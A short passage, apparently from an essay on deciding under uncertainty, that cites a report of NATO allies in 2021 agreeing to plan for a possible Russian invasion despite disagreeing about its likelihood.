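Governments can also reach the same conclusion without calculating. By the end of that month of briefings in 2021, the NATO allies still disagreed about whether Russia would invade. Jones reports that they agreed to start planning for an invasion anyway, because they would lose only some time if the Americans were wrong.
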